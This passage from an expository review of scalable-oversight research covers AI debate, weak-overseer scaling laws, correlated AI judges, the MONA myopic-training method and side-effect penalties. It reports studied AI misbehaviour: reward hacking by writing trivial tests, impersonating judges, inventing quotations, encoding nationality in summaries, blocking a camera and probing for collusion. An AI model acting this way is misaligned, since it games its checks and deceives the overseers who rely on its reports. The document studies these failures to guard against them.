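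Then there is the question of whether the bearings will last. With the earlier values, the switch saves 10 points and a failure costs 30, so it is worth making if the chance of failure is below one third. One model estimates 25 per cent from the manufacturer's tests. Another points out that these tests took place on dry roads and estimates 45 per cent. This is a real improvement on judging from the order form, but the owner still has to pick a forecast. At 25 per cent, the switch is worth 2.5 points, and at 45 per cent it is worth −3.5. Her rating will teach the purchasing assistant whichever she believes. (Hindsight simulation would show her an outcome, but the simulator would have to make the same forecast.)

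The owner has not asked about the supplier's staff. A model that looks for omissions might suggest that she ask, but if she replies that the supplier's payroll is not her concern, the policy will still get a good rating.

The policy might also cause a shortage if many firms adopt it. If each of the two hundred firms needs 300 bearings a month, they need 60,000 in total, and the factory can't supply them all if it can make only 50,000. The calculation is easy once someone thinks of it, and the models are well placed to think of it because the other firms' assistants may well choose the same policy. But the owner can't see the factory's capacity or her competitors' plans.

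### How well does debate work?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

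Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 per cent). Debate therefore helped people to correct mistakes, but they were still far from reliable, since guessing would have been right half the time. When the researchers combined the weighted votes of several people who judged the same debate, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

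AI judges did not benefit consistently from reading the debates. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model solved a programming task or a visual puzzle, a second copy of that model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model that solved the task. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

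| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

Debate helped in the three critic-judge pairs where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

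A less adversarial format than debate may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. The weakest judge's results were on average 6.3 per cent better than with debate, but those of two stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse.

These experiments tested debate as an aid to judgement. When debate is used as a training method, it also has to keep working as the model learns to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge did not know the correct answers, but the researchers did.

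Without a critic, the solver soon learned to deceive the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did so in almost every answer.

The solver reached a peak accuracy of 74.7 per cent with a critic that trained alongside it, compared with 72.6 per cent without one and 77.3 per cent when trained on the correct answers. With the critic, its accuracy also stayed close to the peak. This matters more than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

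The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They think a debater will probably learn to manipulate the judge unless the rules prevent it. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them, although letting the solver reply undid much of the damage. The owner of the trailer firm might believe invented wear statistics just as often if she could not look them up.

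### When a weak model oversees a much stronger one

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. They had language models play four oversight games, then used the results to predict how often an overseer would succeed against a model with a general rating 400 points higher.

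| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping from a company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50 per cent of the time. Encouragingly, more capable judges generally did better, while more capable debaters did not become noticeably better at misleading them. In the backdoor game, among the stronger models, greater ability helped attackers more than defenders, mainly because more of the flaws they planted worked.

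Oversight can be done in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each stage has a smaller gap in strength to cover, but errors can accumulate because every stage has to succeed. Suppose the final model is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and the game gives overseers an advantage worth 400 points. By the formula that Engels and colleagues use, the chance of success is 9 per cent with one stage, 25 per cent with two, 33 per cent with four and 27 per cent with eight. Adding stages helps until the added risk of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. If the game favours the model that is trying to escape oversight, a single stage appears to be best.

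None of these studies compared an evaluator's judgement with a real outcome that came later. The mathematics problems, programs and puzzles had known answers, so the researchers could tell who was right. The wargame covers five simulated months, but another language model made up the events and decided whether the AI had escaped. Mafia has six players whose actions affect one another, but the game is short and the result is clear at the end. Good results on these tasks are evidence that assistance helps with complexity, but much weaker evidence about whether it would help someone foresee a bearing failure or a shortage caused by two hundred firms.

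### Assistants that make the same mistakes

An owner who asks nine AI models to review an order might feel safe if they all approve, but the models could all be making the same mistake. If each model were wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority would be wrong less than once in 1,000 cases. But if all nine are wrong in the same 5 per cent of cases, the majority will be wrong at least that often, and adding more models that fail in those cases won't help.

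Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the number of effectively independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

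The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could not raise this figure above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent.

The correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But Kohli also found about two effective votes in a test of preferences between chatbot responses.

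Choosing AI judges from different companies may not be enough to make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges' errors are about as correlated across providers as within one provider. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. AI judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A purchasing assistant that underestimates wear in wet weather may therefore get a good rating from a judge that underestimates it too.

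One reply to this objection draws on an earlier study, cited in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), in which a jury of smaller models from different families beat a single large judge on several tests. This is compatible with Kohli's result, because a panel of nine can beat one particular judge even if it provides far fewer than nine independent opinions.

Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two made different mistakes. A developer choosing evaluators should therefore measure how much their errors overlap. This requires cases where the right answer is known, which are scarce for delayed effects. Without them, the developer may not notice that the models share errors, for example because they all learned about bearings from the same manufacturers' brochures.

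### Assistants with reasons to agree

Assistants might also share an interest in giving a wrong answer. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. Even without such cooperation, an assistant that had learned to leave late deliveries out of its summaries would make the purchasing assistant look better.

Christiano and colleagues expect copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than people, because each copy is trained only to solve the problem it receives. They argue that this avoids the politics and conflicting preferences of human organisations. The argument is reasonable if training works as intended, but the assistants are meant to help check whether it does.

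Debate relies on opposing rewards instead. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge's verdict was sampled eight times, and each side's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. If six favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards always added up to 1, so the two sides could not both gain by cooperating within a debate. They could both gain if they also cared about something outside the debate, such as keeping a flaw in the firm's software that both could use later.

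Kenton and colleagues tested whether rewards can override a contrary aim. When they instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training still brought it to about the same peak accuracy as before. They normally instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because doing so earned more reward. When they instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it invented errors throughout training because the judge kept accepting them. The researchers call this a mild test because the bad aims came from instructions, not from earlier training.

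The owner can test her assistants by planting some bad orders among the good ones and seeing which they report. If they approve a planted order, she learns not to rely on them for that kind of problem, whether they missed it or concealed it. But she can only plant problems she already knows how to recognise.

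## Can an agent be trained without optimising for distant outcomes?

AI assistants can help an evaluator judge a wider range of plans. Developers could also stop training the agent towards plans that the evaluator still can't judge. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes training each action only on its immediate reward and an evaluator's forecast of how useful it will be later. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because later rewards don't affect the training of earlier actions, and the evaluator considers later effects instead when approving an action.

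### Tricks that take one step or several

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high return through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps, where no single step is enough on its own.

Suppose the trailer firm's owner asks her purchasing assistant to propose a measure of suppliers' punctuality, and later rewards it for cheap orders that count as punctual. The assistant proposes to count an order as punctual if the supplier ships it by the promised date, regardless of when it arrives. It then buys from cheap suppliers whose parcels spend weeks in transit. The trick works only if the assistant takes both steps, because it gets no reward for the lax measure alone, and the slow suppliers would score badly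 if the firm counted arrival dates.

Multi-step tricks can be much harder to detect than single-step ones. A long sequence of actions offers more ways to mislead an evaluator, early actions can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and the agent can end up in situations nobody has seen before. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step tricks but doesn't address single-step reward hacking, which requires other methods, such as assisted evaluation.

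### The two objectives

At step $t$, the two methods train the agent to choose the action $a_t$ that maximises different sums:

$$\text{Ordinary training:} \quad \max_{a_t}\; r_t + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

$$\text{MONA:} \quad \max_{a_t}\; r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects.

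Suppose the owner gives 0.8 points of approval to a measure based on arrival dates and 0.6 to one based on shipping dates, which she finds a little odd. The assistant can later earn 5 points if the firm counts arrival dates and 9 if it counts shipping dates. Ordinary training without discounting adds these later points to the approval, giving totals of 5.8 and 9.6, so the assistant learns to propose shipping dates. MONA uses only the approval, so the assistant learns to propose arrival dates. This works even if the owner doesn't see through the trick, as long as she likes its first step even slightly less than the honest alternative.

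A discount factor of zero would make the agent just as short-sighted, but without approval it would have no reason to prepare for anything. Approval lets the assistant learn to order parts in winter for the spring rush, because the owner thinks ordering early is sensible.

The agent can also outperform the people it learns from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly optimised MONA agent earns at least as much reward on average as the expert. At every step, it picks an action at least as good as the one the expert would pick.

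### What the agent has an incentive to control

The paper's main theorem uses a diagram with arrows from each action to the things it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its current action, through that thing, to a reward in its objective. Under ordinary training, this week's order affects next week's stock, which affects the following week's stock, and so on. Each week's stock also affects that week's reward, so the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward until the end of the episode.

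Under MONA, the only relevant causal chains run from the action through its immediate result to the immediate reward and the approval. According to the theorem, the agent has an incentive to control these three things but not later states or rewards.

An agent trained on approval can still gain by influencing that approval. In a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan (2025) raised an objection from a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo. Evaluators judge an action by predicting its consequences, so an agent can learn to choose actions whose predicted consequences look better than the real ones will be. Lindner accepts that an agent may win approval by bad means within one step. But he expects the first steps of a multi-step trick to look strange to people, who will then approve of them less even if they can't say what is wrong.

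The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates. An agent could still carry out a multi-step trick if every step happened to look good to the evaluator. It could also have learned a goal that differs from its reward and plan ahead to achieve it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method offers no guarantee.

### An agent that writes its own tests

Their main experiment involved an agent that helps to define the standard for judging its work. The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, handled each problem in two steps:

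1. It read a description of a small programming task and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output that a correct program should give. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not ask whether they covered the task well.
2. It wrote the program. The reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 points for each character of code.

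The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. Both methods used the same scores, but ordinary training, unlike MONA, let the reward for the program influence how the agent learned to write tests.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better programs than at the start. After about 500, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The program passed every test, and leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points. The agent trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

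The ordinary agent earned the higher return in training but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The paper plots these scores as learning curves but doesn't list final values. The researchers also had to tell the model to be a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems to show any improvement. They believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

Filan pointed out that a trivial test can be valid and correct, so the scoring instructions gave the MONA agent no reason to write better ones, yet it did. Lindner said that nothing in MONA pushed the agent towards trivial tests, and that the model scoring them probably favoured thorough ones anyway. His team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the success may depend partly on a preference of the scoring model that wasn't in its instructions. If the owner had scored both punctuality measures 0.8,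 an assistant trained with MONA would have chosen between them out of existing habit.

The agent also sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. MONA does not prevent this trick because the trick takes only one step, but the penalty for long programs discouraged it.

In another experiment, an agent under ordinary training learned to hide loan applicants' nationality in the wording of its summaries and use it in its decisions, while the MONA agent did not. In a simple grid game, an agent under ordinary training learned to block a camera to score twice, while the MONA agent learned to play as intended.

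### Rewarding the process or the outcome

An outcome-based reward scores the result of a whole attempt, while a process-based reward scores its individual steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the usual trade-off for reasoning tasks. An outcome-based reward is hard to cheat if a trustworthy program checks the answer, but it doesn't show which steps helped. A process-based reward gives more detailed feedback, but it often comes from a learned model that can be biased or exploited by the agent. It can also make training unstable and reasoning needlessly long, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026).

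Some developers combine rewards for outcomes with checks on the reasoning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes rewarding a model for a correct answer only if every step of its reasoning passes a check. This discourages the model from reaching correct answers by luck through bad reasoning, but it can still learn to use bad steps that the check doesn't catch.

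Scoring each step is not enough to prevent multi-step tricks. The ordinary agent in the test-writing experiment received a separate score for its tests, but it still learned to write useless ones because they made the later reward easier to earn. Besides choosing what to score, the developer has to choose how far back each reward reinforces the agent's earlier actions, which is what MONA changes.

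*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) works out when process-based rewards preserve the behaviour with the best outcome. Roughly, the rewards must never rank an action with a worse outcome above one with a better outcome. In the punctuality example, the owner's approval breaks this rule because she prefers arrival dates, even though shipping dates lead to a higher score. Her preference would be a mistake if the score were reliable. MONA is for cases where the evaluator has more reason to trust her judgement of a step than the final score.

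A short-sighted agent also needs a good immediate reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on small grid puzzles in which the visible reward differed from the real aim. The models settled on strategies that earned reward locally before they had discovered safer ones, and assigning credit more finely didn't solve the problem. The study does not report testing MONA, but MONA would also reinforce a locally rewarding mistake unless the evaluator's disapproval outweighed the reward.

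### Should the evaluator see what happened?

For MONA to work, approval must depend on what the evaluator expects the agent's action to lead to, not on what it actually leads to. This rules out methods that score each step by working backwards from the final outcome.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when a developer breaks this rule. In the loan experiment, they replaced the usual approval with a score based on results. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from the agent's summary, and the quality of that decision set the summary's score. Although the training was still short-sighted, the agent again learned to describe applicants of one nationality more favourably, and the frozen copy then based its decisions on nationality without mentioning it.

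This conflicts with the hindsight study by Liang, Hu and colleagues, in which showing evaluators the outcome made a shopping chatbot far less harmful. Each approach prevents a failure that the other allows. If a customer in that shop gave approval under MONA, the lie about 8K resolution would still earn more approval than the truth, because it works in a single step. A customer who saw the outcome would discover the lie. But hindsight fails if the purchasing assistant gets the workshop to record all bearing failures as misuse by customers, because an owner who reads the records in week twenty sees no defective bearings and rewards the cheap order. Under MONA, the assistant's reward in week one doesn't depend on how the records look in week twenty.

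Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight feedback addresses flattery, which is a single-step problem, but risks encouraging multi-step tricks. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they consider it safer to rely on foresight and handle single-step problems in other ways, such as assisted evaluation.

Simulated outcomes might offer a compromise. The paper ranks six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

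1. The evaluator predicts whether the action would help her to finish the task herself.
2. The evaluator predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues.
3. A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the prediction.
4. The evaluator finishes the task in a simulator and bases her approval on the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in the simulator.
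6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The researchers expect the evaluator's own prediction of an action's usefulness to be the right choice in many cases. A simulation in which the evaluator finishes the task is riskier because the agent could nudge her into unknowingly completing a trick, as it did with the frozen copy. If the agent finishes the task instead, every trick is rewarded unless it relies on something missing from the simulator.

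The hindsight study comes closest to the fourth option, since the customer makes the purchase after the chatbot has finished. There was little danger of a multi-step trick, because the chatbot had no later actions to prepare for and couldn't change the table of product features. In a case like this, a simulated outcome can expose a lie without giving the agent much new to exploit.

Simulating twenty weeks of purchasing would be different, because a full simulation would have to include the assistant's later orders, emails and records. The owner could instead simulate only the wear on the bearings, using data that the assistant can't alter, and use the result when she gives her approval. That would improve her forecast without rewarding the assistant for what it later does to the records.

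The evaluator can probably also see what happens immediately after an action. A reply in the comments on a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also called *MONA*, recommends allowing this for agents that use a computer, where an evaluator could see which page a click has opened. This would catch many simple mistakes, but not a bearing that fails in week twenty.

### What the method gives up

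A MONA agent won't learn a good plan whose early steps look pointless to the evaluator. The developers doubt that the method could have produced AlphaGo's surprising 2016 move, because human experts didn't foresee the move's value. The agent could explain an unusual plan before the evaluator judges it, but a persuasive explanation can also win approval for a bad plan.

For delayed effects, the more serious drawback is that the agent learns nothing from mistakes the evaluator didn't foresee. If the owner believes that the cheap bearings will last, she approves the order, and MONA strengthens the assistant's tendency to buy them. When they fail in week twenty, the penalty doesn't affect how the assistant learns to order bearings. Ordinary training on episodes of twenty weeks or more would at least pass the penalty back to that decision. MONA protects against tricks that the agent would learn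 for the sake of a later reward, but training on real outcomes is more useful when the harm is an accident that nobody predicted.

The owner can learn from the failure and disapprove of such bearings in future. But if she revises her approval every time she sees the assistant's results, its training gradually comes to depend on outcomes again. The paper doesn't say how much of this revision is safe.

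Shorter steps don't solve this problem. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest step that an evaluator can judge accurately. Signing a two-year supply contract is clearly too large a step, since it can do all the damage at once. But even one small order for bearings has an effect that appears twenty weeks later.

A developer can also relax the method so that the agent optimises for the next few rewards too. In the grid game, looking further ahead helped the agent when the evaluator's forecasts were poor, but when it looked too far ahead, it used the camera trick again.

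MONA doesn't bring third parties' interests into the approval either, and it can't prevent a shortage that many sensible orders cause together.

Training agents without optimising for distant outcomes might make them less likely to collude, since two short-sighted sellers did not keep prices high in experiments by Keppo and colleagues. But it could also bring back the rush orders that repeated dealing discourages, unless the owners rewarded restraint with their approval.

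Farquhar and colleagues tried to test directly whether MONA prevents collusion, using two agents that bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. Under ordinary training, the agents explored such deals, for example by signalling their limits through tiny differences in their opening bids, but they ended up competing, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the training set-up and call the result inconclusive.

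### Is it worth using yet?

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems at the time. They thought developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking, so they recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for when even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They also warned that an agent trained to avoid a monitor's penalties may learn to hide its behaviour. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) confirms this risk.

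Part of their reasoning was that serious reward hacking was still uncommon. That is harder to argue now. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), modern agents often cheat by writing the expected answers into their programs or by exploiting the tests themselves. This strengthens the case for some remedy, but not always for MONA. Whether MONA would help depends on whether the agent cheats in a single step or uses earlier steps to prepare.

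There is little later evidence about the method itself. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the original team's published data, without a full new run, and confirmed that the agent in the grid game cheated 91.5 per cent of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect approval signal, calculated from ideal play, with one that a model had learned from examples. The best agent still never cheated, but it did what it was supposed to do only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with perfect approval.

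Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, and most of his results come from a single run. The agent may have learned too little to cheat. With more training, it might have become useful, started cheating, or both.

A developer considering MONA would also want to know how much it lowers performance on ordinary work. The published experiments don't show this, because the researchers chose tasks in which cheating was easy to produce and measure. Farquhar and colleagues said in the discussion of their blog post that they would like to see tests on more ordinary tasks, but that the core team had moved on to other projects.

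## Can an agent learn to avoid side effects that nobody rates?

MONA and assisted evaluation can't prevent a harm that the evaluator doesn't care about or doesn't foresee even with help. Developers could instead try to make the agent avoid harmful side effects even if nobody has rated anything like them. One approach subtracts points when the agent changes its surroundings more than it needs to. Another relies on the agent's general understanding of what people want.

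### Penalising lost options

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares two irreversible changes. One agent breaks a vase that stands on the shortest path across a room. Another breaks eggs because its task is to make an omelette. A good penalty for side effects should make the first agent go around the vase without stopping the second from making the omelette.

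At each step, the agent receives its usual reward minus a penalty:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had acted differently or not at all. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues propose measuring the deviation by relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state $s$:

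$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

$|S|$ is the number of possible states. In the simplest version, $R(x; y)$ is 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$ at all, and 0 if it can't.

In a simple example, a robot moves on a grid with two rows of three squares. It starts at the top left, a vase stands in the top middle, and the goal is at the top right. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. The direct route breaks the vase, takes two moves and earns 0.98 points. Going around takes four moves and earns 0.96, so without an additional penalty the robot learns to break the vase.

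There are 11 possible states, five with the vase intact and six with it broken, because the robot can stand in the vase's square only after breaking it. Before the vase breaks, the robot can reach all 11 states. Afterwards it can reach only six, so the deviation is 5/11, or about 0.45. With $\beta = 0.2$, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.09 points. This lowers the direct route's score to 0.89, so the robot goes around the vase without the designer having to mention vases.

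### Attainable utility preservation

Comparing every pair of states is impractical in anything much larger than this grid. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead look at how an action changes the agent's ability to score well on a set of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses the reward

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}$$

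where $Q_i(s, a)$ is the best return the agent could get on goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The weight $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$.

The goals can even be random. Suppose the designer creates three goals by giving each of the 11 states a random value between 0 and 1. The score a very patient robot can attain on a goal depends almost entirely on the highest-valued state it can still reach.

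| Random goal | Best value if the robot waits | Best value after it breaks the vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The changes add up to 0.30 and the values for waiting add up to 2.65, so the ratio is 0.11. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in the paper, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.08 points. The direct route is then worth 0.90, so the robot again goes around.

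For each random goal, there is a 5 in 11 chance that the vase is intact in the goal's best state. With five goals, there is a 95 per cent chance that breaking the vase lowers the attainable score on at least one. Turner and colleagues also found that five random goals were enough in their own grid worlds.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. AUP achieved the best outcome in all five of the 2019 grid worlds, compared with three for relative reachability and two for an agent without a penalty. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to do as well if it used the same baseline and penalized gains as well as losses, so AUP's random goals may not have been its main advantage.

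*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die on their own. The agent earned points for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that its reward didn't mention. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network had derived from random exploration. The table compares AUP with ordinary training.

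| Task | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% of ordinary training | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Caution didn't always make the agent less useful, but it still caused many side effects under AUP. AUP also can't prevent harmful mistakes during training, because the agent is still learning to avoid them.

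### Compared with what?

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) relates the remaining problems with impact regularizers to basic design decisions. One is the choice of baseline. With a bad baseline, the agent can learn to cause harm.

The most obvious baseline is the state in which the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The person eating the sushi would be a change from that state, so the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt. A purchasing assistant with this baseline would lose points whenever the workshop used up bearings, and could learn to stop the workshop from using them.

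Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. With most versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Similarly, an assistant could renew a supply contract that was about to lapse, earn its reward and then cancel the contract.

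Both research teams preferred to compare each action with doing nothing at that step, as in the AUP formula. This removed both incentives in their experiments, but it assumes that doing nothing is an acceptable default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

Late payment shows the same weakness. An assistant that leaves a supplier's bill unpaid is doing nothing, so it gets no penalty, while paying the bill changes the firm's bank balance and may incur a small one. The developer could make prompt payment the default, but would then have to know in advance which defaults are decent, and the penalty was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

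### Effects that come later

Comparing the outcome immediately after an action with the outcome of doing nothing misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole after that step. By the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the agent is never penalized.

To catch this, the researchers simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing more, once with the vase on the belt and once without. In 2019, Turner and colleagues compared the two futures nine steps ahead. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later step, giving the step $k$ steps ahead a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. If each step is a week and $\gamma = 0.95$, an option lost from week twenty onwards counts 36 per cent as much as one lost immediately.

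An impact penalty can make an agent give weight to a harm that its reward omits, but only if the simulation predicts that harm. In the grid worlds, the researchers had a perfect model of the environment. The trailer firm has no such model of wheel bearings. If its simulator doesn't predict the failure in week twenty, or stops in week ten, the penalty won't reflect the failure.

### Changes that people want

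An impact penalty depends on how much the agent changes its environment, whether or not anyone minds. If the trailer firm's owner wants to replace all her suppliers, the penalty discourages this as strongly as an equally large change that she would hate. The agent will replace them only if the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty.

AUP penalises even increases in what the agent can do. Turner and colleagues chose this so that the agent would be penalised for preventing its own shutdown, which lets it keep abilities it would otherwise lose. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hinder desirable changes.

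The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose. In the 2019 experiments, agents with $\lambda$ above 1 never reached the goal, because reaching it ended the episode and their ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. In SafeLife, agents with a high enough penalty stopped moving.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP to language-model agents and let $\lambda$ adjust itself. Several weaker models, the overseers, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action, and the system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus $\lambda$ times the penalty. It then updates the weight:

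$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed after the action, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the developer will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, one violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level when one action in ten is a violation.

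They tested this on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records ethical violations such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers. The table shows averages over ten runs of one game.

| Target rate of violations | Actual rate | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |
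| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target reduced violations by about 40 per cent without reducing reward, while the strictest reduced reward by about a quarter. Setting a target is better than guessing $\lambda$, but the system has to find out after each action whether that action did harm. In the experiment, further calls to Sonnet provided that judgement, so the harm was in effect rated.

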